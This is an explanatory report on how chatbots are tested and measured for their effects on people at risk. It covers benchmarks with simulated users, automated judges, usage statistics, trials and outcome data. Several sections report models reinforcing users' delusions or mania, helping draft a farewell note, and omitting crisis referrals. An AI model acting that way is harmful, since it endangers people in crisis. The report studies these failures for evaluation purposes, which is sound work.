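# Whether AI companies are moving from testing capabilities to assessing effects on human safety

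## What is the difference between testing what an AI system can do and assessing what it does to people?

AI safety testing means checking artificial intelligence systems for risks of harm. For most of the field's short history, researchers have tested only the system itself, giving a model questions or tasks and grading its responses. Human-impact assessment is a wider family of methods for finding out how an AI system affects people's safety, health or judgement. It applies to self-driving cars and software that helps doctors as much as to chatbots. Chatbots are the easiest place to start, partly because so many people use them. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported that ChatGPT, the company's chatbot, had more than 900 million weekly users.

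### Five kinds of evidence about one conversation

Suppose someone tells a chatbot that they are thinking about suicide. Researchers can study that situation with a capability test, a behaviour test, a usage measurement, a human study or outcome data. All but the capability test count as human-impact assessment.

A capability test measures what a model can do, without studying anyone affected by it. *Competency of Large Language Models in Evaluating Appropriate Responses to Suicidal Ideation* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2025) reports one such test, run in July 2024. It used a questionnaire from the training of mental health professionals, in which a fictional patient makes 24 despairing remarks and two clinicians reply to each. Three chatbots rated every reply from –3 (highly inappropriate) to +3 (highly appropriate). The score adds up the distances from suicide specialists' ratings,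 so lower is better. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 36.7, ahead of professionals who had just finished suicide-intervention training, while Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 54.5, about level with untrained school staff. Those models are long out of date, but McBain and colleagues pointed out a limit that still applies. Rating replies takes a different skill from holding a conversation, so a model that recognises a bad reply may still write one.

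A behaviour test examines how a model replies to prompts or simulated users that represent people at risk. A simulated user is a language model that plays a person with a given profile. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), the profiles varied in how high the suicide risk was and how openly the person talked about it. Clinicians and four other language models then graded the transcripts using the same written criteria. A test like this can show that a chatbot misses a veiled hint or never asks a follow-up question, but not how its replies would affect a real person. Likewise, the scores in *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for high-risk mental health conversations, measure how well a model recognises and handles the risk present in a conversation, and do not predict a later suicide attempt. The simulated conversations also stopped at 20 turns or 4,000 words, whereas some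 real users drift towards a crisis over days or weeks, according to *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*.

Usage measurement estimates how often risky situations or responses occur in real conversations. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that about 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. This is a prevalence figure, the share of users, messages or conversations in which something occurs during a stated period. It is also an indicator, a measurable quantity that stands for a harm nobody can observe directly. No laboratory test could have produced this estimate, which would come to 1.35 million people a week if the share still held at 900 million weekly users.

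The same OpenAI announcement also reported a test of model behaviour. Automated judges found that the new GPT-5 model complied with OpenAI's desired behaviour in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, against 77% for its predecessor. OpenAI chose these conversations because models were likely to fail on them, and warned that the error rates do not represent average traffic, so the test does not show that 9% of those million-odd people got a bad answer.

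Real conversations also contain things that a test writer is unlikely to think of. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,000 sessions with Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, which employs most of the research team. One user had developed a private code of shapes and colours to refer to self-harm and how close the danger was. A separate safety filter missed the coded messages, but the chatbot interpreted them correctly and offered crisis resources. Conversation logs don't record what happens to users after a session ends.

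To find out whether the chatbot changed anything for the person, researchers need a human study. Such a study measures changes in real participants, ideally after randomly assigning them to use the system or not. In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 185 adults to use a therapy chatbot, use ChatGPT or complete assessments only, and measured their depression, anxiety and well-being. Random assignment makes the groups alike at the start, apart from chance differences, so researchers can attribute a sufficiently large difference at the end to the chatbot.

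Trials that measure chatbots' effects on people tend to be too small to detect rare harms. About 49,000 people died by suicide in the United States in 2023, roughly one in every 6,800 residents. At that rate, a group of 185 ordinary adults would have an average of one such death every 37 years. A trial of that size can detect a shift in mood but reveals almost nothing about deaths. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026) points out that many trials also cover chatbots designed as therapy. Those trials don't show how or why people turn to general-purpose chatbots for emotional support. People also tend to engage with chatbots much less outside a trial than in one.

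Outcome data are counts of injuries, deaths, medical errors or other harms that happened while a system was in use. Aarhus University's *New research* describes a search of the health records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in Denmark for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT". In 38 patients, chatbot use seemed to have made the illness worse, most often through delusions, suicidal thoughts or eating disorders. The records document harm to identifiable people, but they cannot establish that the chatbot caused it, since some of these patients might have got worse anyway. The 38 cases also cannot be used to calculate a rate, because the search could find a case only if staff had mentioned the chatbot in the notes, and the researchers think that many more went undetected.

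### Three layers, and why context matters

Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), at the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, had already proposed a similar classification with different boundaries. Their paper, *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, sorts evaluations into three layers by what they target. The capability layer covers the system and its technical parts, including its training data, filters and outputs. The human interaction layer covers who uses the system, what they want from it and what it does to them. The systemic impact layer covers the institutions, economy and natural environment around the system.

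Their worked example is misinformation. At the capability layer, an evaluator can measure how often a model produces false statements, but not whether people believe them. Viewers are more likely to be deceived by a believable falsehood from a source they trust than by a fake video of a cat scuba diving, so at the human interaction layer the evaluator has to show the material to people. Such experiments can reveal effects that inspecting outputs would not. In earlier research that Weidinger and colleagues cite, warning labels on some false content made the unlabelled content look more accurate. At the systemic layer, the concern is public trust in media and shared knowledge, which depends partly on whether a society has fact-checkers and other sources people consider authoritative.

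The reasoning behind the layers comes from safety engineering. In industries that handled hazardous materials in confined settings, engineers used to check each component for ways it could fail and treat the combined checks as a safety assessment of the whole system. That works badly where people and software interact freely, because their interactions can cause an accident even when no single part has broken. Weidinger and colleagues apply this reasoning to AI, arguing that context determines whether a capability leads to harm.

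The argument applies even to dangerous knowledge, which capability tests have traditionally covered. A model may produce alarming text that adds little to what people can already find with a search engine. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) therefore proposes that researchers measure uplift, the difference between what people achieve with an AI system and what they achieve with ordinary tools alone. Measuring uplift requires human participants, even though the people eventually harmed would be others.

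The five kinds of evidence do not correspond neatly to the three layers. Capability tests belong to the capability layer. So do most behaviour tests, even though they deal with people in distress, because Weidinger and colleagues reserve the human interaction layer for work with human participants, including the monitoring of real use. In 2023 they considered the use of simulated participants too immature to support responsible decisions about AI development. Usage measurements and human studies belong to the human interaction layer. Outcome data can fall in either the human interaction layer or the systemic layer. One patient's relapse belongs to the first, but counts across a health service or a country begin to describe a systemic effect.

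These boundaries affect how to read the best available baseline. The DeepMind group collected the safety evaluations of generative AI (systems that produce text, images, audio or video) that it knew of up to 10 October 2023. *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI* (Weidinger and Isaac, 2023) reported how they were split.

| Layer | Share of evaluations, 2023 |
|---|---|
| Capability | 85.6% |
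| Human interaction | 9.1% |
| Systemic impact | 5.3% |

*Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024), the published version of the survey, covers more than 200 evaluations and calls the shortage outside the capability layer a "context gap". In a survey of about that size, 9.1% is roughly twenty evaluations.

The 85.6% includes tests for stereotypes, toxic language and other harmful output, some of which would count as behaviour tests rather than capability tests in the narrow sense. The figures also cover published methods rather than company conduct, so they leave out any studies of users that companies kept to themselves. Weidinger and colleagues note that companies seldom disclose such work. Even when a method has been published, companies may not have run it before a release.

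All the suicide research above appeared after that count, so the percentages are out of date, but the problem behind them remains. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a gap between how models perform in tests before release and how they perform in the world. It cites a medical study in which models with strong benchmark scores gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) attributes part of the problem to tests of how models tend to behave, which usually don't account for who the user is. Researchers have begun to build tools for the neglected layers, including *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), which covers physical, psychological and social effects.

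Capability tests are still necessary. They are easy to repeat, and developers can run them before anyone is exposed to the system. Weidinger and colleagues cite Collingridge's dilemma, which is that a technology is easiest to shape early, when evaluators know least about it, and becomes harder to shape as they learn more. If a model might help someone build a weapon, developers can't wait for outcome data, because it would come only after an attack. That is a good reason for frontier safety frameworks, developers' published policies on which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards, to rely on early tests. It is a much weaker reason to rely on early tests alone for a product that hundreds of millions of people already use.

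### Who is in a position to assess the effects

Context includes the product around the model. A developer builds a model, and a deployer puts it to use in a product, vehicle, clinic or workplace. OpenAI is both when it runs ChatGPT, but many deployers pay for access to a developer's model through a programming interface. In March 2026, Cantor, Huang and colleagues put 30 suicide-related questions to five models, 100 times each through the consumer product and 100 times each through the interface (*Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, 2026). On the questions clinicians had rated as very high risk, the models answered directly 4.6% of the time in the consumer products and 24.8% through the interface.

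The likely explanation is that consumer products carry extra safeguards, such as moderation rules and standing instructions to the model. Cantor and colleagues sent their questions through the interface without any such instructions, so they expect many real products to fall between the two figures. Even so, a good result for ChatGPT does not show how a video game character running on the same model would respond to a child who confides in it.

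Weidinger and colleagues assign the main responsibility for the capability layer to developers, for human interaction to application developers (in effect, deployers), and for systemic impact to governments and other outsiders. This division is sensible but has an obvious weakness. A deployer such as a game studio has the users but may have no safety researchers, and the developer that employs those researchers may never see the users' conversations.

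### What would make it a norm

A careful study by one company does not establish an industry norm. Weidinger and colleagues set four conditions for evaluation to have an impact: the relevant evaluations exist, developers run them regularly, the results have real consequences, and the work becomes more standardised and independent. The signs of a norm are similar: many companies assess what their systems do to people, they do so at each release, outsiders can check the assessments, and the results alter decisions.

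OpenAI's announcement of October 2025 offers limited evidence on two of these signs, regularity and breadth. The company said that it would add emotional reliance, meaning attachment to a chatbot at the expense of a person's relationships, wellbeing or obligations, to its standard safety tests for future models, along with mental health emergencies other than suicide. This commits OpenAI to regular testing but does not show that the testing has happened, and it covers only one company.

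There is less outside checking. OpenAI published further details in an addendum to the model's system card, the document in which a developer reports a released model's safety tests. It also had clinicians grade responses. But the company recruited those clinicians, wrote the definitions of good behaviour and held the conversations, so this was a first-party evaluation, in which a developer assesses its own product. In a third-party evaluation, an outside body does the assessment. Weidinger and colleagues also want some outside tests kept secret from developers, because a developer that knows a test can train its model to pass it, and the score then stops measuring safety.

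The announcement looks better when judged by whether the assessment had consequences, since OpenAI retrained the model and reported about 65% fewer unsatisfactory responses on suicide and self-harm in real use. But people were already using the product when those improvements were made. A harder test is whether a finding about harm would have delayed the launch, and this can be tested only if the company finishes the assessment before launch.

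## How are AI models tested for the way they treat people at risk?

Researchers test how a model treats people at risk mainly by staging conversations. A simulated user talks to the model, and another language model, the automated judge, grades the answers against criteria that clinicians helped to write. Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, used this method in August 2026 for the broadest independent evaluation so far. It says the method avoids exposing real people in crisis to bad answers and allows a fair comparison, because the same simulated user can talk to every model.

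### From clinical judgement to a score

Testing starts with clinicians deciding what a good answer looks like. Simply refusing to answer is seldom enough. In *DistressBench* (2026), a test of how models handle suicide and self-harm, a good answer recognises the signs of distress, responds with appropriate empathy, calms the situation without endorsing harm and connects the person with human help available where they live. These aims are too vague for a grader to apply, so clinicians turn them into narrower criteria, such as whether a reply asks directly about suicidal thoughts.

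Transluce worked with more than 30 clinical experts, from organisations including the American Psychological Association and Crisis Text Line, to define 14 behaviours to grade. Seven have a well-understood effect on people in crisis. The other seven are less clear-cut behaviours that Transluce found during the evaluation.

Next, a simulated user plays the person in distress, following a written profile that can specify the person's age, circumstances and state of mind, as well as what they want from the chatbot and how much they will reveal. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), a study in *Nature Medicine*, includes in its supplement the simulated users' instructions, the judge's grading scales and the instruction sheet for the clinicians who checked the results.

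Licensed clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the 718 conversations in *DistressBench*, which cover 23 kinds of case and vary in the person's age group, intent and stage of crisis. Clinicians probably know better than a language model how people in crisis write. Unlike a simulated user, though, a script can't respond to the tested model, for example by answering a perceptive question.

The test conversations then usually run for several turns. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* explains that a single reply isn't enough because some behaviour, such as encouraging someone to depend on the chatbot, does damage only through repetition, and some appears only after several exchanges. ImpactBench stops after six turns, while *K-Bench* goes up to 20. Transluce's conversations average about 20 messages, counting both sides. *DistressBench* has a separate annex of 20 hostile test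 conversations that run to roughly 40 turns each.

The automated judge gives each transcript a verdict on every criterion. Transluce's judges produced more than a million results, far more than a panel of clinicians could grade by hand. A final calculation combines the verdicts into a rating for the model. Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026), most of them at the mental health company Spring Health, divide their own suicide-risk test, VERA-MH, into the same three steps of simulating the conversations, judging them and rating the model.

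Because the judge is itself a language model, experts have to check its verdicts. In ImpactBench, the majority of experts agreed with the judge in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed. Some of that agreement is due to chance, since two graders who tossed coins would agree on half of all yes-or-no verdicts. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible beyond chance. If chance agreement is 50%, kappa is (83.3 − 50) / (100 − 50), or about 0.667, which is the value ImpactBench reports. Agreement between the judge and the experts was therefore two-thirds of the way from chance to perfect.

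Automated judges can't be expected to agree perfectly with clinicians, because clinicians disagree among themselves. According to OpenAI, experts who rated ChatGPT's responses in October 2025 reached the same conclusion only 71% to 77% of the time. Systematic errors are more worrying than random ones. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) compared automated judges with human experts across 70,000 ratings of replies to people seeking counselling. The judges tended to score too generously, and they were less reliable on safety and empathy than on how informative a reply was. A developer that relies on such a judge could overestimate how well its model treats people at risk.

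Simulated users also need to be checked against real ones. Stamatis and colleagues point out that otherwise nobody knows how closely the test resembles real use. *K-Bench* compared its synthetic patients directly with real conversations between people and AI systems, and Transluce adjusted its simulated users with anonymised information about how people talk to ChatGPT and Claude.

### One invented conversation, three scores

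Suppose clinicians want to know whether a model notices that someone is in crisis when the person doesn't say so. They write a profile for Orla, a 41-year-old in Ireland who has decided to end her life. She opens with a practical request and will admit her decision only if the chatbot asks.

Orla first asks for help wording a text to her sister, who is going to take Orla's dog for good. The model writes the text and wishes her well with the move. Orla answers that she isn't moving; she is just very tired and wants everything settled by Friday. The model then asks whether she is thinking about suicide, and she says yes. In its third reply, it responds kindly, urges her to ring her sister tonight and gives the number of an American crisis line.

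The clinicians have attached points to each criterion, with a penalty for harmful behaviour, and the judge fills in the verdicts.

| Criterion | Points | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Responds to the warning signs in the second message | 3 | Met |
| Asks directly about suicide | 4 | Met |
| Encourages contact with someone she trusts | 2 | Met |
| Gives a crisis service that she can reach from Ireland | 4 | Not met |
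| Helps her settle her affairs after she confirms the danger | −5 | Did not happen |

The model earns 9 of 13 possible points, or 69%. The same conversation might get a perfect score on a test that checks only whether any reply broke the developer's safety policy, since none of the three replies encourages suicide or explains how to carry it out. The model would fail a third test, which checks whether a model that has recognised a crisis then provides the right resource. Developers and researchers use versions of all three, so a percentage is hard to interpret without knowing which kind of test produced it.

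A judge who sees only the request for a text about a dog, and not Orla's profile, will find nothing wrong with the first reply and will miss that the model helped her prepare for her death.

*Safe for Whom?*, a December 2025 study, compared how evaluators rated the safety of the same AI advice with and without knowing the user's circumstances. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the advice, which covered health and money, for people in more and less vulnerable situations. For highly vulnerable people, the rating fell from 5 out of 7 (safe) to 3 (somewhat unsafe) when evaluators knew their circumstances. Advice on cutting calories, for instance, may be sound for most adults but dangerous for someone recovering from an eating disorder.

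When the researchers added details about users' situations that people said they would realistically mention, the ratings did not improve significantly. A test can therefore overstate safety, even with prompts like those people actually write, if the judge knows no more about the user than the chatbot does. Testers can avoid this problem with simulated users, because each one has a written profile that they can give to the judge.

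### What OpenAI tests before a release

In October 2025, OpenAI promised to make emotional reliance and mental health emergencies part of its standard testing. It did so with its next main model, GPT-5.1, whose system card lists both among the safety checks done before deployment. The mental health tests cover conversations in which a user shows signs of delusions, psychosis or mania.

OpenAI scores its models' responses on mental health and emotional reliance with a measure it calls "not_unsafe". The score is the share of responses in which an automated judge finds nothing that the relevant OpenAI policy forbids. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports that between the August and October 2025 versions of ChatGPT's default model, the score rose from 0.273 to 0.926 on mental health and from 0.507 to 0.976 on emotional reliance.

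Those are very large improvements, but OpenAI picks test conversations that its existing models handle badly. The old model was therefore bound to score poorly, and a new one would probably do somewhat better even without special training, because it would fail on different cases.

At first OpenAI used fixed dialogues and graded only the final reply. It has since added what it calls dynamic benchmarks, in which a simulated user pursues a difficult conversation and adapts to the model's answers, and the judge checks every reply along the way. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for an August update to ChatGPT, gives these scores:

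| Subject of the simulated conversations | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | GPT-5.6 Sol, August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 0.984 | 0.991 | 0.981 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.987 | 0.989 | 0.961 |
| Self-harm | 0.816 | 0.967 | 0.901 |

The self-harm score fell from 0.967 to 0.901, which means the failure rate tripled from 3.3% to 9.9% of messages. The drop was statistically significant, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

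The score is calculated per message, so it does not show how many conversations contained a failure. If each conversation had ten replies from the model, a score of 0.901 would mean about one bad reply per conversation on average. If the failures were all in a few conversations that went wrong from beginning to end, about 10% of conversations would be affected. If they were spread as evenly as possible, nearly all would be. If each reply failed independently of the others, the share would be 1 − 0.901¹⁰, or about 65%. One bad reply may be enough to harm a person in crisis, so it would be useful to publish the share of conversations with any failure alongside the existing score.

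OpenAI ran these tests at the model's lowest reasoning setting, which is how most people use it, and without the extra safeguards ChatGPT adds. OpenAI also tested the new model with real users and saw no increase in undesirable responses about self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance. The company said it would investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results. The simulated users may have been harsher than real ones, or the online trial may not have been sensitive enough to detect rare failures.

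OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September for the next generation, renames the measure "safe completion rate" and extends it to the model's actions as well as its words. It reports that Astra matched or outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol across all safety evaluations. New tests on self-harm and violence use conversations much like Orla's, in which no single message reveals the danger. They follow training that OpenAI says teaches ChatGPT to connect warning signs across a conversation without overreacting in ordinary ones. OpenAI ran the new tests both on the model alone and with a safeguard that combines safety signals from a user's separate conversations.

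However, a reply can comply with every policy and still be cold, vague or useless. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (September 2026) addresses this with an open benchmark that the company developed with more than 80 licensed mental health experts. It covers emergencies as well as far more common conversations about stress, a difficult relationship or how to support someone else. A machine-written news brief, DoNews' *OpenAI发布心理健康对话基准MentalHealthBench* (2026), reports that the benchmark contains 1,215 synthetic conversations in 19 languages and 5,262 weighted criteria, or a little over four per conversation. Scoring would therefore resemble the table for Orla more than a simple check for violations.

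OpenAI added MentalHealthBench to its release documents within weeks. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), dated 7 October, and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated 26 October, each have a section on it alongside the simulated-user tests. The tests had become routine at OpenAI a year after the original promise.

OpenAI has tested behaviour towards under-18s separately since August 2026. In that month's system card, GPT-5.6 Sol's best score against the teenage standards was 0.987, on self-harm, and its worst was 0.808, on eating disorders. Astra scored higher in all six categories. OpenAI ran Astra's tests with the protections for minors switched on, but ChatGPT applies them only to users it knows or predicts to be under 18. A 15-year-old whom the system takes for an adult gets the adult rules, so the under-18 scores don't measure how Astra would treat that user.

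### What the other developers share

Anthropic and Meta also report results on HealthBench, a test OpenAI created that grades free-text answers to health questions against written criteria. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) cites 2026 documents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in which HealthBench is the core of the health testing. Google is not among the three, but it may run tests of its own.

A shared test makes it easier to compare companies, but any weakness in the test affects all of their results. One weakness of criteria-based grading is that long answers have more chances to satisfy a criterion, so a company that published uncorrected scores could gain points just by making its model wordier. OpenAI corrects its own results for length by subtracting 2.99 points for every 500 characters above 2,000 and adding the same amount for every 500 below. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 52.1 out of 100 with answers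 that averaged 1,514 characters, and the correction raised its score to 55.0.

HealthBench also mostly covers topics other than mental health, so a developer's overall score is little evidence of how its model treats someone in crisis. *HealthBench-Psych* compared 20 models on the 610 HealthBench conversations that bear on mental health, using a panel of three judges from different companies so that no single developer's model decided the grades. The leading models were statistically tied, so even this subset barely separates the best models.

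### What an outside evaluation found

Companies choose which of their own results to publish and how to define a failure, so an outside test that judges all their models by the same standards is more useful than another system card. Transluce tested 77 model variants released between May 2024 and July 2026. They came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, SpaceXAI and Thinking Machines in the United States and Britain, and from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China. Transluce ran more than 50,000 conversations between these variants and 157 simulated users, an average of about four for each pairing. The simulated users portrayed people experiencing suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, and Transluce designed many of them as difficult edge cases.

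Newer models did much better than older ones. They almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and they more often helped the person connect with human support. The biggest difference was in how often models reinforced delusions and mania. GPT-4o, Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 did so in 69% to 82% of the simulated conversations, and the newest models in about 2% to 36%.

A model at the upper end of that second range still reinforced a delusion or a manic state in more than a third of these conversations, eighteen times as often as the best one. Both models were new, so the progress cannot be explained simply by models becoming more capable. Developers evidently differ in how much they have done about the problem, or in how well their efforts worked.

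The remaining failures tend to occur when a person expresses distress through a request for help with a task. Recent models will still help with a short story even when details suggest it is about the user's own suicide, and they occasionally help write a farewell note. Axios' *Study* (2026) quotes Sarah Schwettmann, Transluce's chief scientist, as saying that models "aren't great at detecting that". Creative writing about suicide is a hard case because novelists and grieving people have good reasons to ask for it, so a model that refused every such request would do better on this measure but serve many people worse.

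Transluce also compared the developer interface, which most outside evaluators use, with the apps that most people use. Apart from the banners that show crisis resources, the models were not generally safer in the apps. Cantor and colleagues found the consumer products more cautious, but the two studies measured different things. Cantor and colleagues asked single, explicit questions, which a product's filters can catch. Transluce's simulated users talked at length, and the danger often lay in the context, such as a delusion that builds up over 20 messages, where those filters may do little.

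Transluce could test GPT-4o and other models of its generation only through the interface, because they were no longer available in their developers' apps. Some of the difference between older and newer models may therefore come from safeguards that the older models had in the apps but lacked in the test.

Transluce needed the companies' help for parts of this work. OpenAI and Anthropic gave it anonymised information on how people use their chatbots for mental health support, and both companies, along with Google DeepMind, gave it privileged access to study how the apps differ from the interface. Transluce has published a template of its legal agreements with the three companies. It also disclosed the conditions of its work under AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, so that readers can judge whether those conditions affected its independence. Most third-party evaluations disclose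 considerably less. However, this access depended on the companies' consent, and Transluce does not mention similar access from the other five developers.

Transluce published the transcripts, the simulated users' profiles and the grading criteria, so anyone can check the findings. But a developer could also train its next model on the test, a danger that Weidinger and colleagues warned of. A second round of testing would therefore need new simulated users to be as convincing as the first.

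### When a model sees the crisis and stops there

*DistressBench*, which appeared in October 2026, tested 25 leading models and found that their main weakness was omitting necessary steps, rather than producing harmful output. In 35.3% of the conversations in which a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis, it still missed at least one step that the clinicians had specified, such as mentioning a particular crisis service. Orla's conversation would be one of these.

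Nix (2026), in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, reported the same pattern for *TIME* that month: chatbots are good at spotting distress but frequently fail to refer people to resources. Voss (2026) then attributed the study to the company Scale AI in an article whose title, *35% of AI Chatbots Fail Mental Crisis Interventions*, turned a share of conversations into a share of chatbots. Its text gives the figure as 35% of test conversations, but *DistressBench* counted only those in which the model had fully recognised the crisis. The figure also includes conversations in which the model offered some help but left out one required step, so it does not mean that a third of people received no referral.

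Models scored lower in longer conversations, averaging 68.5% against 74.2% for single messages. Voss attributed this to models falling back on empathetic language instead of practical referrals. That may be right, but *DistressBench* offers no explanation because the clinicians' labels for individual turns were not reliable enough to support one.

The result is compatible with Transluce's more positive one because the two use different standards. Models can refer people to human support more often than they used to and still miss the specific service that a clinician would have named. The result is harder to reconcile with *K-Bench*, which concluded in September that current models can perform remarkably well when risk emerges over a long conversation. *K-Bench* also covers domestic violence and substance misuse, so the two tests differ in subject as well as in criteria. Until someone runs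 the same models through both tests and has the same clinicians grade the transcripts, it will be hard to tell how much of the disagreement comes from the models.

A missing referral looks like the easiest failure in these tests to fix. A product can detect the user's country and display the right helpline number without changing the model, which is roughly what the banners in consumer apps do. Services built on the developer interface are harder to fix, because they show a banner only if the deployer adds one.

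### Testing for harm outside a crisis

Most people who use chatbots are not in crisis, but chatbots may affect them in slower ways. ImpactBench, released in October 2026 by a team led from the MIT Media Lab, is meant to cover these effects too. It draws 809 metrics from 26 existing benchmarks, on subjects from emotional health to money and legal rights. Each metric describes one observable behaviour, good or bad. Simulated teenagers and adults, given the same goals, put models into situations where that behaviour might appear. Ten models were tested in 48,540 conversations, six for each pairing of metric and model.

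The models showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7% of evaluations, but avoided the undesirable behaviour in only 53.1%. An earlier version of *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* reports a gap of 38.6 percentage points between the best and worst models in avoiding harm, compared with 15.9 points in being helpful. A buyer who compared chatbots only on helpfulness would miss most of the difference between them.

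ImpactBench's simulated users put pressure on the model, and the benchmark counts a broad range of behaviour as undesirable, so the 53.1% figure does not mean that chatbots hurt people almost half of the time. The weakest area by far was learning and skill development, where models avoided the undesirable behaviour in only 16.3% of evaluations. One example is completing a student's task without teaching anything. Many students want that, and whether it harms them depends on how often they do it and what they would have learned otherwise. Averaging such cases with responses to suicidal users produces a number that is hard to interpret as a measure of safety.

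The ranking of the models also shifted with the choice of benchmarks, the age of the simulated user and the weight given to each part. The scores for separate areas are therefore more useful than the overall score. Anyone who doubts a verdict can check it against the transcript on the project's public website. ImpactBench relies on earlier research to link each behaviour to an effect on people. Where that research is limited, a model can score badly for harmless behaviour or score well despite causing harm that no metric yet covers.

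## What do companies learn about harm from real conversations?

A company that runs a chatbot has records of conversations with real people, not just simulated users, but it must search those records to learn about harm. According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, OpenAI's investigators for a time searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. In October 2025 the company published estimates of how many ChatGPT users show such signs. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude chatbot, followed in January 2026 with a study of conversations that could distort users' judgement. Later that year it let outside researchers use its data to investigate their own questions.

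### From conversations to percentages

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced Anthropic's analysis tool, gives three reasons why staff could not simply read all the conversations: users confide sensitive personal and business information, reviewers would have to read distressing material, and people send far more messages each day than any team could read. Companies also have a commercial reason to keep usage data private, because it can reveal information about their customers to competitors.

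Companies measure usage by having software read conversations. Researchers write a question, such as whether the user shows signs of mania, and a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) or a general language model answers it for every conversation in a sample. Tallying the answers gives a rate. Staff see the categories and percentages but not the text of the conversations.

Questions without fixed answers, such as what people ask Claude to help with, take more steps. Clio, which Anthropic has since renamed Anthropic Insights, uses a language model to describe the request in each conversation. It converts each description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, groups the descriptions whose numbers are close together, and generates a title and summary for each group. These groups can reveal a problem that nobody had thought to count.

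To protect privacy, the models are instructed to leave out identifying details. Clio also drops any group with too few accounts or conversations, and a final check removes summaries that still contain private information. In a test on 19,476 synthetic conversations, Clio put 94% into the right topic category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, so expense is not a good reason to avoid measuring. However, the 94% figure applies only to topics, and distress is harder to recognise.

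OpenAI staff read some conversations in order to intervene. When a user appears to be planning to harm others, OpenAI sends the conversation to a small team that can ban accounts. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing content in ChatGPT messages. Even a much larger team could not work out how common a problem is from flagged conversations alone.

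### How many ChatGPT users show signs of distress

OpenAI's October 2025 estimates cover psychosis and mania, suicide, and emotional reliance. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users that month, according to Tech.eu's *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman* (2025). Multiplying each estimate by this user count gives the head counts in the last column.

| What the conversations contain | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
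|---|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05%, including implicit signs and suicidal thoughts | 1.2 million |
| Signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The last column adds up to 2.96 million, but some users show more than one kind of sign, so the number of different people could be anywhere between 1.2 million and that total. The two percentages for suicide also measure different things, because someone who only hints at suicidal thoughts would add to the share of messages but not to the share of users.

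A weekly rate doesn't show how many people are affected over a year. The yearly share would stay at 0.15% if the same people showed explicit signs of suicidal planning every week, but would reach 7.8% if they were different people each time. These would be very different problems for a company, and OpenAI did not indicate in its announcement which is closer to the truth.

OpenAI calls the figures initial estimates that may change materially. Its detection system must allow some false alarms to catch enough real cases, and because these conversations are so rare, small changes in method can affect the estimates a lot.

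The count also depends on how the chatbot behaves. Orla, the invented user in the previous section, revealed her intention only in response to the chatbot's question. Without that question, her conversation would have contained no explicit sign of planning, and a count like OpenAI's could have missed her. Better questioning by the chatbot could therefore raise the measured share even if its users felt no different.

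None of these percentages measures harm caused by ChatGPT. Some people in any large population are suicidal or psychotic, and many of them would be without a chatbot. The attachment figure comes closest to measuring an effect of the product, since nobody can become attached to ChatGPT without using it, but OpenAI counted "potentially heightened" attachment rather than any resulting harm.

OpenAI's announcement also included percentages that describe ChatGPT's replies rather than its users, such as the 65% fall in unsatisfactory responses on suicide and self-harm. Compared with the mid-August version of GPT-5, such responses also became 65% rarer in difficult mental health conversations and about 80% rarer in those involving emotional reliance. These figures don't measure how many users were in distress, and that number could keep growing even if a company greatly improved its answers.

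The announcement doesn't give the rate of poor replies before or after the update, so it is hard to estimate how many people the improvement affects. A 65% fall could take the rate from 20% to 7%, or from 2% to 0.7%. If each of the 1.2 million people with explicit signs of suicidal planning received one relevant reply a week, 84,000 replies a week would still be poor in the first case and 8,400 in the second.

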